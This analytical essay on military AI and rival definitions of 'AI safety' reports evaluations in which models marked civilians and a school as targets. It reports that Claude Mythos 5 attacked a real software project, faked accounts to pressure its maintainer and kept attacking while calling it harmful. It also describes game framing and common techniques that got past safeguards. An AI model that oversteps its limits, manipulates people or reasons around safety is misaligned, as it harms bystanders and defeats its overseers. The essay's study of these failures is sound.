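In November 2026, the AI evaluation company Vals AI examined what models would do inside a weapons system. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises, and EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the sample was 14 models from eight developers.

The researchers built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armored vehicles, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets in images from kamikaze, bomber and observer drones. Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers as targets.

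In a battlefield survey, models reported whether people were visible at each location. A strike followed each positive report, and the model received an image of the aftermath. In one version, the model also chose where to send the drone next. In the example that Vals AI shows, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations and received aftermath images after 20 of its reports. When shown a picture of people lying on the ground, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote "Must not overthink safety" in its reasoning and reported a human below.

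Models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of the area around the school and the military complex in Minab. Many of the models marked the school as a target.

None of the developers' classifiers blocked a request, and the models seldom refused. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and that almost all did so when told it was for a game. No developer's models did especially well. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on how AI models can be tricked into marking civilians as targets, reports that Anthropic's models performed worst and calls this ironic.

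The study measures whether models will mark targets when asked. Vals AI notes that it didn't set out to test how accurately models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful in war, or how well they would do in real military work. The results are therefore not an error rate for Maven or any other system in service. The difference between willingness and accuracy matters most for the images with civilians in them. A model that marks an ambulance may have mistaken it for a troop carrier, or may have recognized it and marked it anyway because the request was for targets. An army would need to know which, since better vision would fix only the first problem.

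They weaken Albergotti's suggestion that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab, at least for a model that only looks at a picture. He had in mind a system that compares images over time or searches the internet, which is a different and probably easier task.

Michael and Vals AI would also disagree about a model that hardly ever refuses. Vals AI, which worries that armed groups could misuse such a model and calls for new safeguards and alignment training, would consider it unsafe. Michael, who fears a refusal in the middle of an operation, would consider it dependable. Neither can tell from the refusal rate whether the marked building is a school. Anthropic's published research on conventional weapons also emphasizes misuse, with examples of people using AI for surveillance and weapons work.

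The results also suggest that Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons depended much more on its contract than on its models' training. If the department had accepted the contract terms and then ignored them, Claude itself might not have been much of an obstacle.

### The dispute and the Senate bill

When Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In May, the Pentagon signed new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. A federal judge overturned Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in late August, according to The Intercept, but that didn't restore the relationship. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the dispute as ongoing in October.

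The bill in that article comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would cover companies with defense AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the department about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and important vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of establishing that the problem is material.

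These duties would give the department information that it now gets only if a supplier volunteers it. But in keeping with the bill's title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, the duties Vincent lists mostly concern theft, sabotage and models that act on their own. A supplier might have to report a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo as a vulnerability, but none of the listed duties would require the supplier to measure how often such mistakes happen.

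## Competing proposals for what "AI safety" should mean

Whether a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo counts as a failure of "AI safety" depends on how people define the term. Three cases show where the main proposals differ:

- **The pathogen.** A model gives a novice enough correct help to make a dangerous virus.
- **The misread report.** A model in a targeting system misreads a document, and the wrong building goes on the target list.
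- **The agent.** A model working on its own attacks outsiders, although its developer doesn't want it to.

Something close to the agent case happened in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

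### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three views of what makes research AI safety research. The Safety Conception requires that the research aim to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly or entirely to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes research insofar as it applies safety engineering methods to AI.

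| | The pathogen | The misread report | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Included | Included | Included |
| Catastrophic Conception | Included | Excluded, unless the mistake could lead to something much larger | Included as an early sign of loss of control |
| Engineering Conception | Included as far as engineers can analyze how the harm would happen | Included | The test setup is included, but philosophical work on why agents might seek power is not |

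The Catastrophic Conception does not easily exclude the case in which a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The mistake was ordinary, but it nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers would endorse the broad Safety Conception if asked, but that these researchers often speak and act as if a narrower one were true. They argue for adopting the broad conception in practice. They judge each proposed conception by whether it explains why the research programs that people already recognize as AI safety belong to one field, and whether it helps reduce the harm that AI causes.

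On the first criterion, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such material, so the Catastrophic Conception separates these problems arbitrarily. The Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical work that has been central to the field, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. Harm reduction covers all of this work.

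For the second criterion, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and consults experts only by how much they are likely to reduce harm from AI. The second does the same after excluding everything that isn't about future catastrophes, and the third after excluding everything that doesn't use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect both restricted communities to prevent less harm, because some of the best projects may be among those excluded. They also object that the Catastrophic Conception works as gatekeeping. Under it, two teams could run the same experiment on today's models, but only the team that claims its results will carry over to future systems would be doing "AI safety".

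The first argument is reasonable, although the problems it groups together have fairly little in common. The model in the pathogen case gives correct answers, while the model in the misread-report case gives a wrong one, so greater accuracy would make the first model more dangerous and the second less. Researchers in one field can work on both problems, but they shouldn't expect one solution to work for both.

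The second argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a community that correctly ranks projects by how much harm they prevent will prevent the most harm. Real communities have to estimate that harm, and their estimates may be worst for rare disasters. A city that tries to rank every repair on its merits may keep choosing potholes over a flood wall because it has complaint figures only for the potholes. Reserving part of the budget for the wall is cruder but might save more lives. In response to a related worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes would still come first if it deserved to. They suspect that it doesn't, but they give no estimate.

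### Does the broad concept set a standard?

The Safety Conception classifies research projects, not products. A funder can use it to decide whether a study of mistranslation is AI safety research, but it doesn't establish how many mistranslations are too many for an army. The engineering definition of safety doesn't give a number either, but it applies to a particular system, and anyone using it has to ask how much risk is tolerable.

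This limits how much the broad concept can help with the problem that Khlaaf and Myers West describe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that the Catastrophic Conception lets developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as "safety-washing". The broad concept could allow something similar. A vendor that paid for a study of biased translations could truthfully say that it does AI safety work, but an officer who heard this would learn nothing about the targeting software.

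Their practical recommendations may help more than the definition. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they don't want AI companies to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. In April 2025, a combined team at OpenAI would have been responsible for both the biological tests of o3 and its rate of made-up answers, which had doubled. Someone would still have had to decide what rate was too high.

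Harding and Kirk-Giannini's concept of "AI safety" wouldn't cover every moral question about AI. It excludes research on legitimate power and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, unless the research also aims to reduce harm. For example, an important study of whether a government has the right to let a machine decide who gets parole might not count as safety research.

### Safety as engineering

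Khlaaf's version of the engineering proposal would require developers who call a system safe to identify its hazards in a stated use and show that the risk is below a threshold, which someone would have to set. Roel Dobbe puts more emphasis on people and organizations. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats an AI system as a combination of software, people and institutions, and safety as a property that emerges from all of them together. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same system-safety perspective.

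In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) match three of the 2016 paper's problems to real cases and look for what the original framework misses. That framework sorts problems by where the technical design went wrong. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". In the example of the misread report, if the model's maker had announced that it misreads 5% of documents, the error would not be unexpected and so would not count as an accident, even though the building would still be the wrong one.

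*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two classes. According to the paper, many accidents happen "even when everything in a system works as intended", so a better score doesn't establish safety. The case of the school in Minab fits this description if Maven simply displayed the record it received.

The engineering approach also explains part of the agent case. Connecting a hacking model to the real internet during a test is an obvious hazard, and the first choice in system safety is to design the hazard out. Anthropic had already found the same hazard elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without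 internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. AISI now writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, which is consistent with the system-safety approach.

The model's behavior is harder to fit into a hazard analysis. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. As they added information, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit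 instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Engineers can list "the model attacks someone" as a hazard and put barriers around it. But they would have trouble estimating how likely an attack is, because the model's answers about the attack didn't predict what it would do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that harm from autonomous agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Barriers are ordinary engineering, so the claim is too strong there, but it is about right for the mismatch between the model's answers and its actions.

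The pathogen example shows a different weakness. System-safety engineers can deal with harm that involves no failed component, as in Leveson's reactor example, but they need a system with a boundary and someone in charge of it. The novice, the public chatbot and the laboratory supplier don't form a system that anyone runs.

The same difficulty arises when harm comes from several uses together. Suppose two rival armies each install an AI warning system, and each judges its own to be acceptably safe. If each system classifies the other army's precautions as preparations for an attack, the systems could together push both countries toward a war that neither safety case covered. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends widening an analysis as far as necessary to find how losses could occur, but neither army can inspect the other's software.

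None of this refutes Khlaaf's argument, which doesn't require AI safety to be *only* engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognize that some writers merely want to apply lessons from safety engineering to AI, and they object to the stronger view that safety engineering's methods define the field.

### The case for putting catastrophes first

Supporters of a focus on catastrophic risk can argue that one engineered pandemic could kill more people than decades of misread reports. They can also point out that engineers have learned much of what they know from accidents, which isn't an acceptable way to learn about pandemics or about AI that nobody can switch off.

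Commercial incentives strengthen the case for concentrating on catastrophic harms. Customers who keep getting wrong answers complain or switch to a competitor, which gives developers a reason to make their models more accurate. That pressure is weaker for misuse, because a model that helps a stranger make a virus can still serve its other customers well. More capable models also tend to make fewer ordinary mistakes while becoming more useful to attackers. On this view, a field that divided its attention equally among all harms would spend much of it on problems the market is already reducing.

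By 2026, supporters could also cite dangerous abilities that developers and governments had observed. OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project without anyone asking it to. The behavior isn't limited to one model. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. (The result depends partly on the wording. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of the models.)

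In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, Congress's auditor, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for misuse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two plans involved homemade bombs and two involved the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment once per platform, and that the companies say they have improved their safeguards since.

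Four successes in four attempts show that such plans could be obtained, but don't establish how often an attempt would succeed. The test also didn't involve biological or chemical weapons, for which Anthropic, at least, maintains stronger protections. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can save an attacker weeks of work, but only indirect evidence about pathogens.

The GAO finding also fits poorly with the definitions developers and legislators have adopted. A homemade bomb that killed 60 people would exceed SB 53's casualty figure, but it isn't one of the weapons the law lists, and the model would not have acted on its own. GAO notes that the information wasn't new, so the plans would probably also fail OpenAI's "net new" test. The finding is a strong reason to take misuse seriously and a reason not to limit "safety" to the harms that frontier frameworks call severe.

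The argument from incentives doesn't fully apply to military use. A company notices when its chatbot gives a customer a wrong invoice, but an army may never find out who was in a building it destroyed. The people harmed by the misread report aren't the software's customers, and neither are the victims of a pandemic. Market pressure therefore can't be relied on to make targeting software accurate.

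Even if the case for focusing on catastrophic risks succeeds, it justifies giving those risks priority, not excluding other harms from the definition of "AI safety." Anthropic and OpenAI could spend most of their safety budgets on pathogens and rogue agents while still treating a misread report as a safety failure.

### The pluralist proposal

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would rather widen the range of people and purposes in the field than settle on one definition. They warn that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safe AI for other reasons, give the public the impression that the field is only about extinction, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. They instead place AI safety within the wider tradition of technological safety, with room for different motives and methods.

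They want to keep existential risk within AI safety, and call it a significant area of research and policy debate. They hope researchers from other backgrounds will bring fresh perspectives to it. They also argue that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple, because some technical problems belong to both. For example, corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it, matters for a warehouse robot today and for a much more capable system later.

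All three test cases fit within the pluralist field. A biologist could work on the pathogen, an engineer on the misread report and a computer scientist on the agent, without agreeing on which case matters most.

The proposal is less useful when researchers compete for the same money or a minister's time, because it describes who may take part but, unlike the Safety Conception, offers no rule for choosing between projects. The three drawbacks are also predictions, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review can't show whether talk of extinction deterred anyone, because it counts and classifies papers. A survey of researchers who left the field, or an experiment that presented the same safety rule with different justifications, would be a better test.

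### Using separate words

Another option is to use separate terms for the different problems now grouped under "AI safety". People have already tried parts of this approach. Krueger recalls that some researchers adopted "AI existential safety", and Britain put "security" in its institute's name. A full version of the proposal would use "existential safety" for threats to humanity's survival, "security" for theft, attack and misuse, and "reliability", which already has a definition in engineering, for whether a system performs as specified.

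Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, because they think it would lose the benefits of working on related harms together. They read "AGI safety" (for artificial general intelligence), a phrase used by the researcher Richard Ngo, as another name for the whole field of AI safety rather than for a part of it.

The test cases don't fit neatly into single categories either. The pathogen is a security issue, and also an existential safety issue if it could kill most of humanity. "Reliability" covers only part of the misread report, because a system can reliably display an outdated record. The agent used a cybercriminal's methods, but AISI, despite its new name, describes the incident as an alignment failure.

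Separate terms are more useful for distinguishing claims than for dividing researchers. If a developer gives an army a document called "safety evaluation", an officer may think it covers the army's use of the model. A document called "biological misuse evaluation" is much harder to misunderstand. Using specific names like this would address Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about misleading terms without requiring anyone to change jobs or conferences.

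### Misalignment in a military system

Distinguishing misalignment from unreliability is especially important in defense. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls misalignment a "separate but related problem" to unreliability and gives three differences:

- Greater capability tends to fix an unreliable system, but it can make a misaligned one worse. A targeting system that has learned to target the wrong things may simply become better at finding them.
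- A misaligned system may pass its tests because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior there. In one experiment, an agent trained to reach a coin always found the coin at the right-hand end of the course. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went right.
- An unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may keep working toward the wrong objective and resist correction.

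The distinction is useful, but an army couldn't immediately tell from a wrong target which problem it had. Suppose a model has learned that a walled compound with several buildings is a military base, because nearly all such compounds in its training images were, and it then marks a school as a target. CNAS could call this a wrongly learned objective, while an engineer could call it a failure to validate the model under realistic conditions, but both would want to test the model on images of walled schools.

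Järviniemi and colleagues offer a better way to tell the problems apart. Mythos 5 also misread the situation during its attack, often concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers found many clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no such arguments that the maintainer was real. A merely careless model would probably make mistakes in both directions, but Mythos 5's all favored finishing the task.

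An army could look for the same pattern in a targeting system. If it mistakes schools for bases about as often as bases for schools, it probably needs better data or a better model. If nearly all its mistakes add targets, something in its training may be rewarding it for finding them. (Unbalanced training data could have the same effect, so the pattern would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of misalignment.)

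CNAS also argues that ordinary alignment training may not suit military work. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but soldiers may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and use force. A model that refuses to help deceive anyone could be well aligned for the public but badly aligned for a military planner. Alignment therefore depends on the use and setting, as safety does in engineering, so a developer's general alignment results can't replace an assessment of the particular military system.

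OpenAI's outside experts made that assessment by prompting its models about high-stakes military situations, but the AISI incident casts doubt on this method. In the simulated replays, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person. A model's correct answers about the laws of war may therefore not show how it will act during a long task. No one has established that this gap between answers and actions extends from hacking exercises to targeting, and CNAS says there has been little research on whether military settings make misaligned behavior more likely.

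CNAS's recommendations combine the two traditions. CNAS wants agencies to assume that a model is working against its operators, then have a red team check whether the agencies' controls would detect and contain it. This resembles the older kind of red-teaming that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, because it tests an organization's defenses as well as a model's answers. The assumption of a hostile model comes from research on loss of control.

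CNAS also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one misaligned model isn't a single point of failure. This may provide less protection than it seems to, because Järviniemi and colleagues found a gap between answers and actions in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.
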